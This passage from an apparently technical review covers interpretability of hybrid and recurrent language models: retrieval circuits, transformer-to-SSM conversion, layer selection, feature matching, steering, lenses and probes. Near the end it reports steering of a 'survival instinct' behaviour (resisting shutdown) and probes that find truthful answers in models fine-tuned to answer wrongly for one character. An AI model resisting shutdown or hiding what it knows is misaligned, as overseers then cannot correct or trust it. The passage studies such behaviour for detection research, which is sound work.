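Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, separated these possibilities with a task that requires two lookups. A story states, among other facts, that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and the model must say where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to work out the key for the second lookup. They copied the activation at the last token from one story into another. In the second story, the fact giving Alice's location named one place, and the fact in the position where her location had appeared in the first story named a different one.

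In Nemotron-H, Alice's location ranked first among seven candidates in 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. The position of the fact also affected the answer, but less. The model therefore carries both a key, in this case Alice, and a pointer to a position.

This experiment also supports the division of labour that Zeng and colleagues found. In the hybrids whose components Kale and colleagues traced, recurrent layers carried the key forward until a softmax layer turned it into an answer. Softmax layers accounted for 95% of that conversion in Nemotron-H, although they are only 4 of its 28 mixing layers. Eight attention heads in one layer were enough to reproduce nearly the whole effect.

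Other hybrids may find entries in ways that neither experiment would reveal. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) classified models' answers by whether the model had found an entry by its position, a matching word or a direct pointer to the answer. Nearly half the answers from RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B fitted none of the three categories.

Real documents are a harder test because the answer may be several tokens long or may not appear in the text. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, asked Qwen3.5-4B questions about texts that averaged 84,000 tokens. They blocked either the softmax layers or the recurrent states from carrying information from the text to the question, while both kinds of layer still processed the question normally. Accuracy was 30.2% in the intact model, 20.2% when only the softmax layers could carry information from the text, and 5.1% when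 only the recurrent states could.

Attention was most useful for copying. When the model could access the text only through attention, it kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the text, but 46% on other questions. Lee and colleagues infer that recurrent layers help combine information from different places. But some of the loss may have another cause, because the recurrent state also influences how a model responds.

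### What the recurrent state contributes

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, argued that retrieval in hybrids depends only on attention. When they switched off all attention in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6, the models could no longer find any item planted in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Jamba achieved near-perfect retrieval with only about 15% of its attention heads.

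These results show that softmax attention is necessary for retrieval, but not that retrieval depends on it "exclusively." Zeng and colleagues brought retrieval to zero in Granite-4.0-H-1B by removing one block of linear layers and leaving all the softmax layers in place. By the same reasoning, their result would show that retrieval depends exclusively on linear attention.

One of Michalak and Abreu's experiments suggests that recurrent layers can also prepare the text for retrieval. When they switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt and switched it back on while it wrote the answer, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 68.8%. The recurrent layers had evidently encoded the planted item well enough for attention to find it later. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where switching off just a few heads during both reading and writing cut accuracy to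 about 20%.

Recurrent states can supply part of an answer by themselves. In the hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied, at least two recurrent layers come after the last softmax layer. The group replaced these layers' states with states from a version of the story with Alice's and Bob's locations swapped. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location over her old one by 2.7. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, and three showed none.

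The edited state rarely changed the model's first choice, because the last softmax layer had already put the original answer well ahead. With that layer's final update left out, the model ranked the location in the edited state first 22 percentage points more often. The effect disappeared in Nemotron-H when the answers were numbers instead of places. Some hybrids can retrieve information through the recurrent state, but this is weaker and less reliable than retrieval through attention.

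The recurrent state matters more than attention for some kinds of information, but not for finding items in dictionaries and lists. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then removed one of their two kinds of memory before giving them a question. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at finding these items when they had only the softmax layers' stored keys and values, but found nothing when they had only the recurrent state.

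The pattern reversed for an instruction to answer in a certain language. Models that kept only their recurrent state retained 70–80% of their success at following it, compared with about 1% for models that kept only the stored keys and values. After reading "Answer only in French", a model without its recurrent state could still name French as the requested language, but it replied to a greeting in English.

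Discarding half of a model's memory may put it in a state that never occurs in normal use. To avoid this, Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the models took the dictionary value from the first text and the language from the second.

The recurrent state's failure at exact lookup is consistent with the Encode–Address circuit. Afendulev and colleagues discarded the state that held the dictionary, but the linear layers then processed the question as usual, so they could still build a query for the softmax layers. A linear layer can be essential for looking up an entry even if it stores the dictionary poorly.

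### How training divides the work

How linear and softmax layers divide retrieval depends partly on which learns it first. Shen and colleagues trained tiny hybrids, with two Kimi Delta Attention layers and two softmax layers, to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. The linear layers learned to do most of the retrieval, even across the longer gap. Five digits are only about 17 bits, so they fit easily in a recurrent state.

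When Shen and colleagues froze the linear layers' weights partway through training, the softmax layers quickly began to learn retrieval. Their gradients, which determine how much the weights change at each step, grew to about ten times their usual size. The researchers conclude that a layer that already retrieves the answer removes the error other layers would have learned from. The linear layers start with an advantage at short distances because their initial settings favour recent tokens.

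They then applied this idea to ordinary language models by freezing the linear layers for roughly the first tenth of training. In a 400-million-parameter hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, the average score on recall tasks rose from 17% to 32%. In a 1-billion-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention, it rose only from 36.5% to 38.1%. In a model half that size, freezing the linear layers also increased the number of attention heads critical for retrieval from one to three.

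Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, saw a similar effect in hybrids whose efficient layers use softmax attention over a short window. The full-attention layers developed retrieval heads later when the window was wider. With enough training, however, hybrids with different efficient layers reached similar long-context performance. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens then severely harmed every hybrid, while the same limit on the efficient layers made little difference.

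Fine-tuning can make a hybrid model rely even more on attention for retrieval. After Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on question answering, its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.6%. When the model could access the text only through attention, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 25.0%, but when it could use only the recurrent states, accuracy stayed at about 5%. Adding training steps in which attention could not access the text improved normal accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points, so the recurrent layers had capacity that standard training left unused.

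The position of the softmax layers also affects whether a hybrid can recall information from its prompt. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* describes 340-million-parameter hybrids that differ only in where those layers are. Only some of the placements led to working recall, though scores on standard language-modelling tests stayed about the same. A hybrid can therefore score as well as the others on those tests without having learned a working retrieval circuit.

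## What happens to circuits when a trained transformer is converted

Training a hybrid from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers often convert a trained transformer. They replace some or all of its softmax attention and train the new model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). Conversion tests whether circuits survive more strictly than comparing two independently trained models does. Researchers can study the teacher's circuits beforehand, and the student usually inherits the teacher's embeddings and feed-forward layers, so both models start with the same directions in the residual stream. If a circuit disappears, a different random seed for pretraining cannot be the reason.

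### Imitating matrices, outputs and predictions

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a Mamba-2 model. Their method, MOHAWK, has three stages:

1. Match the mixing matrices. Each student layer minimises ‖M_teacher(u) − M_student(u)‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between the matrices' entries.
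2. Match the block outputs. Each layer minimises ‖Attention(u) − Mamba(u)‖, which also takes in the values and the output projection.
3. Match the predictions. The student receives the teacher's remaining weights and trains as a whole to minimise −Σ p_teacher(x) log p_student(x), summed over the possible next tokens x.

In the first two stages, u is the teacher's activation at the layer's input, so each layer can train separately and errors from earlier layers don't carry over.

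Bick and colleagues also altered Mamba-2 to make imitation easier. They gave each head its own query and key so that it could copy one attention head, and they initialized the short convolution and the output gate to have no effect. The student turned out not to need either component. Mamba models trained from scratch use the convolution for the association step of induction, but this student begins by copying the teacher's previous-token heads, so it may inherit the transformer's two-layer form of induction instead. Bick and colleagues did not look for either form.

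The table shows what each stage contributed when the whole conversion used 5 billion tokens. The average covers six tests of common sense and language understanding, including the one in the last column.

| Stages used | Average | Predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.3% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| 2 and 3 | 62.3% | 50.6% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 62.7% | 49.2% |
| Teacher | 64.9% | 53.4% |

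Matching the student's matrices to the teacher's before stage 2 added only 0.4 points. Bick and colleagues also found that during stage 2 the student's matrices move away from the teacher's and then back, while the block outputs improve. A layer's output can therefore get closer to the teacher's while its attention pattern becomes less similar.

Hedgehog and LoLCATs convert softmax attention to linear attention. Both start from the teacher's queries, keys and values and learn a feature map that approximates the exponential. Hedgehog trains this map on the attention weights, minimising −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Âᵢⱼ, where A holds the teacher's weights and Â the student's. *LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises the squared difference between the teacher's and student's layer outputs, which avoids storing a weight for every pair of tokens. It then trains small corrections to the attention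 matrices on next-token prediction.

LoLCATs also keeps softmax attention over the most recent 64 tokens in every layer and uses linear attention only for older tokens. With this window, a converted Llama 3 8B scored 52.8% on MMLU after 40 million tokens of training, compared with 66.6% for the original. A version with only Hedgehog's linear attention scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing.

### Does a small error preserve the function?

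If a student layer's error were small enough at every position of every text, the later layers would receive almost the same input and the model would behave almost identically. But training reduces the average error on ordinary text, and that average can be low even if the model has lost a circuit that is rarely active.

Suppose an induction head finds a match at one position in 100 and attends to the first token of the text everywhere else. A student that always attends to the first token never performs induction, but its average squared error is only 0.02, because the error is 2 at the position with a match and zero elsewhere. A second student always puts 0.8 of its weight on the right token and 0.2 on a wrong one. It still retrieves mostly the right token, but its average squared error is 0.08. Hedgehog's loss can also be lower for the first student. If that student gives the matching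 token a weight of 0.0001, its average loss is about 0.09, against 0.22 for the second.

A student may be unable to match the pattern fully, because its state dimension limits the rank of its mixing matrix. On a repeated string of 1,000 different tokens, a recurrent head with a state dimension of 64 cannot match about 94% of the induction pattern's squared weight, however long it trains. Such a head may still copy correctly, so a large matching error doesn't prove that the function is gone.

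Zhang and colleagues measured output error in real conversions and found that, across feature maps and models, smaller errors went with better final predictions, so the measure is useful. But the error was larger for heads with sharp attention, which induction and retrieval need. It was also concentrated in later layers, where it could be 200 times as large as in earlier ones when all layers were trained together. For two models and two feature maps, perplexity was between 19 and 79 after the imitation step alone, and between 3 and 4 after the second step. Making each layer resemble its original evidently isn't enough to produce a working model without further training.

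Further training after conversion can restore good predictions without restoring the original circuits, because it rewards any computation that predicts the next token, even one that doesn't use the new layers.

### Converted models that bypass their linear attention

*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LoLCATs models use their linear attention. The researchers converted two models and also examined a Llama 3.1 8B model that the LoLCATs developers released. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, including MMLU, with parts of the attention switched off.

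| Active attention | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 68.3% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Window and linear | 65.5% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Window only | 65.6% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Linear only | 34.8% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| None | 34.4% | 34.2% | 33.9% |

Removing the linear part made almost no difference to two of the models. Without it, Llama 3 8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, fell from 71.6% to 65.1%. The "linear only" row is harder to interpret because the linear part was designed to read only tokens outside the window, so switching off the window may also have hidden the most recent 64 tokens. Short benchmark questions are also a weak test of a long-range component.

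Another experiment points to the training objective as the cause. When Mistral's linear attention learned to reproduce the full softmax output by itself, it averaged 47.2% without fine-tuning. Training on the attention weights gave 46.9%, so Hedgehog's and LoLCATs' targets worked about equally well here. But when the window and the linear part learned to reproduce the output together, the linear part alone scored only 35.4%, barely better than no attention. The window presumably supplied most of the output, which left little error for the linear part to learn from. In small hybrids trained from scratch, linear layers that learn retrieval early have a similar effect on the softmax layers.

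Benfeghoul and colleagues proposed three remedies: training the linear attention alone and adding the window only at inference, reintroducing the window during a very short fine-tuning run, or switching the window off at random during fine-tuning. In one version of the last method, they switched the window off 90% of the time at first and later only half the time. The resulting models performed much worse without their linear attention, so they did depend on it. This doesn't show that the linear attention took over the teacher's circuits, because the benchmarks require little long-range retrieval.

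### The untrained sliding window

If a converted model relies mostly on its window, the original transformer might do as well with a window and no conversion. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues tested this in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (2026) by letting each token attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent. They kept the first four because transformers direct unneeded attention there, as an induction head does when it finds no match, and break down without them.

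With this window and no training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.8% on MMLU, compared with 74.9% for the original. A version converted to Gated DeltaNet with 100 million tokens of training scored 27.5%. Conversions to two other linear designs, GLA and RWKV-6, scored 25.8% and 24.6%.

The window's success is compatible with the evidence that MMLU depends on retrieval, because the answer options are often close enough to the end of the prompt for the original Gather and Aggregate heads to reach them. Information can also travel further than 60 tokens by moving part of the way in each layer. A high MMLU score therefore shows that a model can retrieve over short distances. The window preserves the softmax heads that do this, while the linear conversions have to relearn the same function.

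Longer conversions suggest that 100 million tokens of short instruction data is too little training. Llamba-8B, which has no softmax attention and trained on 12 billion tokens, scored 60.0% on MMLU in the same comparison, while the untrained window scored 60.6% and the original Llama 65.4%. Better recipes also help. An RWKV-7 conversion of Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.2% with only about 600 million tokens, compared with 70.3% for the window and 74.2% for the original. The very low score for Qwen3-8B therefore mostly reflects that particular conversion rather than a limit of linear attention.

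Better training has not closed the gap at longer distances. The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics problems that require written solutions, MMLU, LongBench (a mixed set of long-document tasks) and RULER, which tests finding and tracking items in long texts.

| Version | MMLU | Mathematics | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 75.1% | 37.9% | 99.9% |
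| Untrained window of 64 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| Untrained window of 512 | not tested | 52.8% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| RWKV-6 conversion | 76.6% | 44.1% | 27.3% | 19.3% |

The small window keeps most of the MMLU score but solves none of the mathematics problems. The RWKV-6 conversion beats even the larger window on LongBench, so its recurrent state must carry useful information over long distances. Both the windows and the conversion lose most of the original model's ability on RULER. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues recommend the window when the training budget is small, and their results support this. They did not compare linear attention with a window given the same amount of training.

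The MOHAWK student came within 2.3 points of its teacher on the average of the six tests its developers used, but Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues list its MMLU score as 24.2%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher. The student's high average therefore did not show that it could still find the right option, even in a short prompt.

### Keeping only the retrieval heads

A few attention heads do most of the retrieval in a transformer, so *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* describes a conversion that keeps those heads and replaces the rest. The researchers zeroed each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B separately and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on the dictionary task, in which the model looks up a key's value. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the others with Mamba-2 heads, and trained the resulting hybrid on 12 billion tokens with the last two stages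 of MOHAWK.

Here "coverage" means the student's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests, divided by the teacher's. The table also shows three of those tests.

| Softmax heads kept | Coverage | Dictionary | Facts from web pages | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 13.2% | 27.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 90.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 99.0% | 71.1% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 99.3% | 72.5% | 43.0% |
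| All 512 (teacher) | 100% | 99.3% | 78.6% | 46.0% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, were enough for most of the recovery. The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because the dictionary task is used both to select the heads and to calculate coverage. Without that task, coverage still rises from about 66% to 93%. The model recovers less than half of its lost performance on MMLU. Results were similar for a conversion of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where keeping ten heads raised coverage from 52.1% to 96.4%.

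The choice of heads matters more than their number. Coverage ranged from 89.3% to 98.3% in hybrids that kept 128 heads in four evenly spaced layers, depending on the layers chosen. With 96 heads in three layers, it ranged from 82.1% to 95.5%.

Once softmax heads handle retrieval, the recurrent state can be smaller. With 20 softmax heads, shrinking the state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered coverage from 95.8% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered coverage to 81.0%. Knowledge scores hardly changed, but accuracy on the dictionary task fell from 99.3% to 90.0% when the dimension was reduced to 8.

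The Mamba-2 heads still contribute to retrieval. The researchers disabled one head at a time in the student with 20 softmax heads, and a head counted as critical if disabling it reduced accuracy on the dictionary task to below 70%. Eleven of the 20 softmax heads and five of the 492 Mamba-2 heads were critical, and disabling one of those five reduced accuracy to 1.6%. The preserved softmax heads are part of a circuit that now includes recurrent heads, which perhaps prepare the query, as linear layers do in Qwen3.5.

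### Choosing which layers to keep

Most methods keep whole layers of softmax attention. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, built hybrids with different numbers of softmax layers and found that scores on commonsense tests stayed almost constant, even with only one softmax layer. Scores on RULER rose steadily as softmax layers were added.

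To choose the layers, they first converted the whole model to Gated DeltaNet. They then restored one softmax layer at a time, trained each version briefly and measured how far its predictions were from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_teacher(x) log(p_teacher(x) / p_student(x))

The final hybrid keeps the layers whose restoration leaves the smallest divergence. With a quarter of the layers kept, it did much better on RULER than hybrids that used other criteria:

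| How the layers were chosen | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 46.1% | 69.0% |
| Damage to associative recall when bypassed | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Error in activations after restoring the layer | 41.9% | 54.1% |
| KL divergence after restoring the layer | 75.4% | 86.3% |

The third row is direct evidence that a small local error is a poor predictor of function. That experiment also restored one layer at a time, but ranked the layers by how closely the student's activations matched the teacher's. The layers chosen this way gave worse retrieval than evenly spaced ones.

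KL selection also depends on which linear layer is used for the measurements. For Qwen2.5-3B, a GLA hybrid scored 69.2% with layers chosen by testing GLA, but 84.1% with layers chosen by testing Gated DeltaNet. If the ranking only measured what GLA cannot do, testing GLA should have worked better. Li and colleagues suggest that testing Gated DeltaNet is a better way to find which of the teacher's layers matter.

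Ranking layers one at a time ignores how they work together. Two layers may be able to replace each other, in which case keeping both wastes one, or they may form two steps of a circuit that needs both. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, chose all the layers at once with a method called FlashMorph. Each layer has a softmax branch and a trained linear branch, blended by a gate α between 0 and 1:

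layer output = α · softmax output + (1 − α) · linear output

All other weights stay frozen. The gates start at 1 and are trained to minimise the difference from the original model's activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the gates. The hybrid then keeps the layers with the largest gates.

FlashMorph also uses squared errors in activations, which worked badly for Li and colleagues. But it measures them only at the answer tokens, on prompts whose answer is a number hidden in a long text, so positions where nothing needs to be retrieved cannot dominate the average. Training the gates on ordinary text instead lowered RULER scores by only 2 to 3 points in a small model, so choosing the layers jointly may matter more than using these prompts.

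The selection step took 2.1 hours of GPU time for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 1,072 hours for KL selection. The next table gives average scores on three tests of extracting facts from text, for hybrids with three linear layers per softmax layer. PostNAS searches among combinations of layers. HALO replaces one layer at a time and measures how much each replacement harms the model.

| Selection method | Lightning Attention | GLA | Gated DeltaNet |
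|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 58.1% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| KL divergence | 54.5% | 58.7% | 69.6% |
| PostNAS | 65.7% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| HALO | 68.1% | 53.1% | 67.9% |
| FlashMorph | 68.1% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

With Gated DeltaNet, KL selection is almost as good as FlashMorph, but with the other two linear layers it is worse than even spacing. FlashMorph is the most consistent method, though its lead is often small. Some hybrids beat the original model's average of 67.9%, mainly because the original does poorly on one of the three tests. Small differences are therefore weak evidence of how well a circuit has survived.

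The methods differ more clearly on longer texts. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the original transformer found the hardest type of hidden item 96.4% of the time. Lan and colleagues report that hybrids with Lightning Attention found it 95.4% of the time when FlashMorph chose which layers kept softmax attention, 90.8% with HALO, 59.4% with even spacing and 4.0% with KL selection. All these hybrids have the same number of softmax layers and had the same training after conversion, so the placement of those layers determines whether the model keeps its long-range retrieval.

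### Which circuits survive

Recall of stored facts survives conversion most easily, at least in the model's behaviour. The version of Llama-3.2-1B with no softmax heads scored slightly higher than its teacher on knowledge and commonsense tests. Conversion copies the feed-forward layers, where GPT-style models add facts about a subject to its representation, and the tests use short prompts that recurrent layers can handle. None of these studies traced the steps of recall in a converted model, so the step that extracts the fact could still differ from the teacher's.

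The Gather and Aggregate circuit partly survives conversion. Llamba-8B has both kinds of head and keeps most of its teacher's MMLU score. However, no conversion discussed here preserves retrieval from long texts or large dictionaries well without some softmax attention over the whole text. About ten softmax attention heads are enough in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the number for larger models is unknown. Choosing the heads with a dictionary task may also miss those needed for retrieval in several steps.

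None of these conversion studies traced the original induction circuit, the naming circuit or function vectors in a student. Students that rely almost entirely on the window probably keep induction over short distances, because their softmax heads still operate within the window, but this is also untested.

The induction circuit would be a good place to start because its two possible forms store information in different places. In the "Marta Quill" example, the transformer stores it in the residual stream at "Quill", and Mamba stores it in the recurrent state at "waved". Patching each position in the teacher and the student would show whether imitation preserved the circuit's components or only its predictions.

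## Shared features and the interpretability tools that carry over

A converted model starts with its teacher's directions in the residual stream, but separately trained models have no common starting point. To find out whether a separately trained transformer and state-space model (SSM) represent the same things, researchers look for features that respond to the same text, even if each model uses a different direction for them. Most of the standard transformer interpretability tools they have tried on SSMs work with little change, but some of the results are easy to misread.

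### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues, who traced the induction circuit in Mamba-130M, also compared that model's features with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of learned directions:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Each direction d is a feature, and f is how strongly it activates on the current token. Training penalises large activations, so only a few features are active at once. The group trained one SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, for a total of 12 SAEs in Pythia and 24 in Mamba.

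They then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they looked through all of Mamba's features for the one whose responses correlated best with it:

match of feature i = maxⱼ correlation(fᵢ, gⱼ)

where f and g are the responses of a Pythia feature and a Mamba feature across the million tokens. The maximum over so many candidates is fairly high even by chance, so the result needs baselines:

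| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features, equally sparse | Below 0.2 |
| Mamba's features | 0.681 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained with another seed | 0.725 |
| Features from a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Two sets of SAEs trained on the same model averaged only 0.806, so the SAEs account for much of the distance from a perfect match. Retraining Pythia lowered the average by 0.081, and replacing Pythia with Mamba lowered it by only 0.044 more. That last gap stayed between about 0.02 and 0.06 when Wang and colleagues changed the text, the SAE design or the number of features, and when they compared models of 2.8 billion parameters. Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291.

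Matching features also tend to appear at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually has its best match near Mamba's layer 10. The early layers depart slightly from this pattern because simple features take up a larger share of Mamba's layers.

### What the small gap leaves open

The features that match almost perfectly are mostly simple, such as features for a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. A pair of features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, while a pair for kinds of written work, such as treatises and biographies, had a correlation of only 0.36. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features and found that correlation fell as complexity rose, even between the two Pythia models.

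One reason is that correlation depends on how strongly features respond as well as on when they do. Suppose two features respond to the same ten tokens in a million. One responds with strength 10 to the first five and 1 to the rest, and the other does the reverse. Their correlation is only about 0.2. Wang and colleagues found most features below roughly that level uninterpretable. A low correlation therefore can't show that Mamba lacks a feature. The group found no feature they could call specific to one architecture, but their measure could hardly have identified one.

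Comparing each Pythia feature's best match in Mamba with its best match in the second Pythia partly corrects for complexity. For more than 60% of features, the two matches were within 0.05 of each other. For 90% of features, the Mamba match was between 0.23 worse and 0.07 better, so a minority match clearly worse in Mamba. Those would be the features to examine for real differences between the architectures.

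The real gap may also be slightly larger than the measured one. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only half as many in the second Pythia, because Mamba has more layers. A larger search finds better matches by chance. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave a higher average, 0.74, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple features. RWKV, another recurrent design, matched less well, averaging 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in reverse.

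The two features in a matched pair respond to the same text, but the two models may compute and use them differently. Any competent language model is likely to have a feature for a single word, because such a feature follows almost directly from the input. The SAEs also take only the residual stream as input, so this comparison could not have found Mamba-130M's induction record, which is in the recurrent state. The result is good evidence that both models make much of the same information available at similar depths, but it does not show whether they obtain that information by the same circuits.

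### Steering, lenses and hidden knowledge

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods that need nothing specific to attention. One was steering, which tries to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They collected pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a behaviour such as hallucination and the other not, and averaged the activations at the answer letter:

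steering vector = mean(activation with the behaviour) − mean(activation without it)

Steering a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. That change was in "survival instinct", meaning resisting being shut down or altered. In BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset, the largest change was 0.20, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy in either model. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-5 responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but its responses were more consistent across layers and steering strengths.

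These effects are modest, and the measurement is biased towards large values because Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the greatest effect at each steering strength. Part of a change of 0.15 could therefore come from picking the best of many layers. The finding that Mamba responds less also comes from comparing just two models.

Recurrent models can also be steered by adding the same kind of vector to the recurrent state, which worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. A single change to the state can also have a lasting effect. The group computed a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", and added it to RWKV-5's state once, just before the reply. The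 model then wrote its story about a dog in French. This agrees with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that the recurrent state in hybrids carries the instruction about which language to use.

The second method was the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The older logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to an intermediate activation h. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction, fitted separately for each layer:

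logit lens: scores = W · norm(h)

tuned lens: scores = W · norm(Ah + b)

In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. This is unsurprising because all these models build their predictions by adding each layer's output to a residual stream.

Unlike the other models, Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so in its early layers both lenses mostly return the current input token. This can make comparisons of the models' early layers misleading. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the shared matrix explains why Mamba's lens predictions are worse than the other models' at the same relative depth. The extra early layers that Mamba uses for simple features might also contribute.

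The third test checked whether a probe can find an answer that a model has learned not to give. A probe is a small classifier, here a linear one, trained to read information from activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B on eleven tasks to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, using only cases where the two characters' answers differ. A score of 1 means the probe always agrees with Alice's truthful answers, 0 that it always agrees with Bob's, and 0.5 that it agrees with neither more than the other.

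The best method, which compares average activations for true and false answers, scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. With logistic regression, a detector that used the probes to flag prompts involving Bob scored 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in BTLM, where 1 is perfect detection. Probe scores varied widely between tasks. In Mamba, the best method scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but about 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring. Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on modular arithmetic in Alice's contexts, so there was little knowledge for the probe to find. It scored 0.77 on squaring, but the probe still failed. BTLM's probes failed on the same two tasks.

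### Attention maps from state-space layers

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* also explains a model's outputs with the attention maps it derives from mixing matrices. It averages the maps of all channels to get one map per layer, so two channels that use the same token in opposite ways can cancel each other and make the token look irrelevant.

In masking tests on image classifiers, the averaged maps were good at finding parts of the picture that mattered. When the experimenters blacked out the highest-ranked parts first, so that lower accuracy indicated a better map, average accuracy was 17.3% for a Mamba model and 20.7% for a transformer with its own attention maps. When they started with the lowest-ranked parts, where a good map should preserve accuracy, the Mamba model did worse, at 34.0% against 40.8%. The paper acknowledges that both results might only mean that the Mamba model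 is more sensitive to missing patches.

These maps cover only the state-space update and leave out the rest of the layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* includes the other parts by writing the layer as a product of matrices:

full map = gate × mixing matrix × activation function × short convolution

Including the convolution changes which token a map of the induction circuit highlights. After "Marta Quill waved. Marta", Mamba-130M retrieves a record it stored at "waved". A map of the state-space update alone should therefore highlight "waved", wrongly suggesting that the model is about to repeat that word. Multiplying by the convolution moves the weight back to "Quill", the token the layer copies.

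Even the full map does not explain why the layer retrieves that record. Wang and colleagues showed by patching that the first "Marta" supplies the key. But the map treats the keys and queries as fixed and follows only the value, so it may give the first "Marta" almost no weight. Attention maps of softmax transformers have the same limitation.

Another problem is that the activation function's output for a sum of token contributions is not the sum of its outputs for each contribution. Mamba applies SiLU, which multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself. If one token contributes 3 to the function's input and another contributes −2, the input is 1 and the output is 0.73. Applying the function to each contribution separately gives 2.86 and −0.24, which add up to 2.62. *LaTIM* uses this separate calculation as an approximation because it gave smaller errors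 than the alternatives tested. The paper also describes an exact version, but it requires training a Mamba model without that activation function.

*LaTIM* tested its maps on models trained to copy a string, where each output token should draw on its counterpart in the original string. In Mamba-2, average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the source tokens, rose from 0.49 with the simple maps to 0.86 with *LaTIM*'s own. In the original Mamba, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.47. Part of the gain may come from the same one-token delay. If the model stores a token at the next position, a simple map would count as wrong in this test even if it correctly showed where the layer reads. A map that includes the convolution could point to the right token.

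### Reading a variable and using it

Probes show that information is present in a model's activations. To test whether the model uses it, researchers often remove the direction the probe found and measure how much the model's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing this direction usually leaves the information in place. Jiang trained small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks on tasks such as parity, where the model must track whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After removing the probe's direction from Mamba's last layer, Jiang fitted a new probe to what remained. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal.

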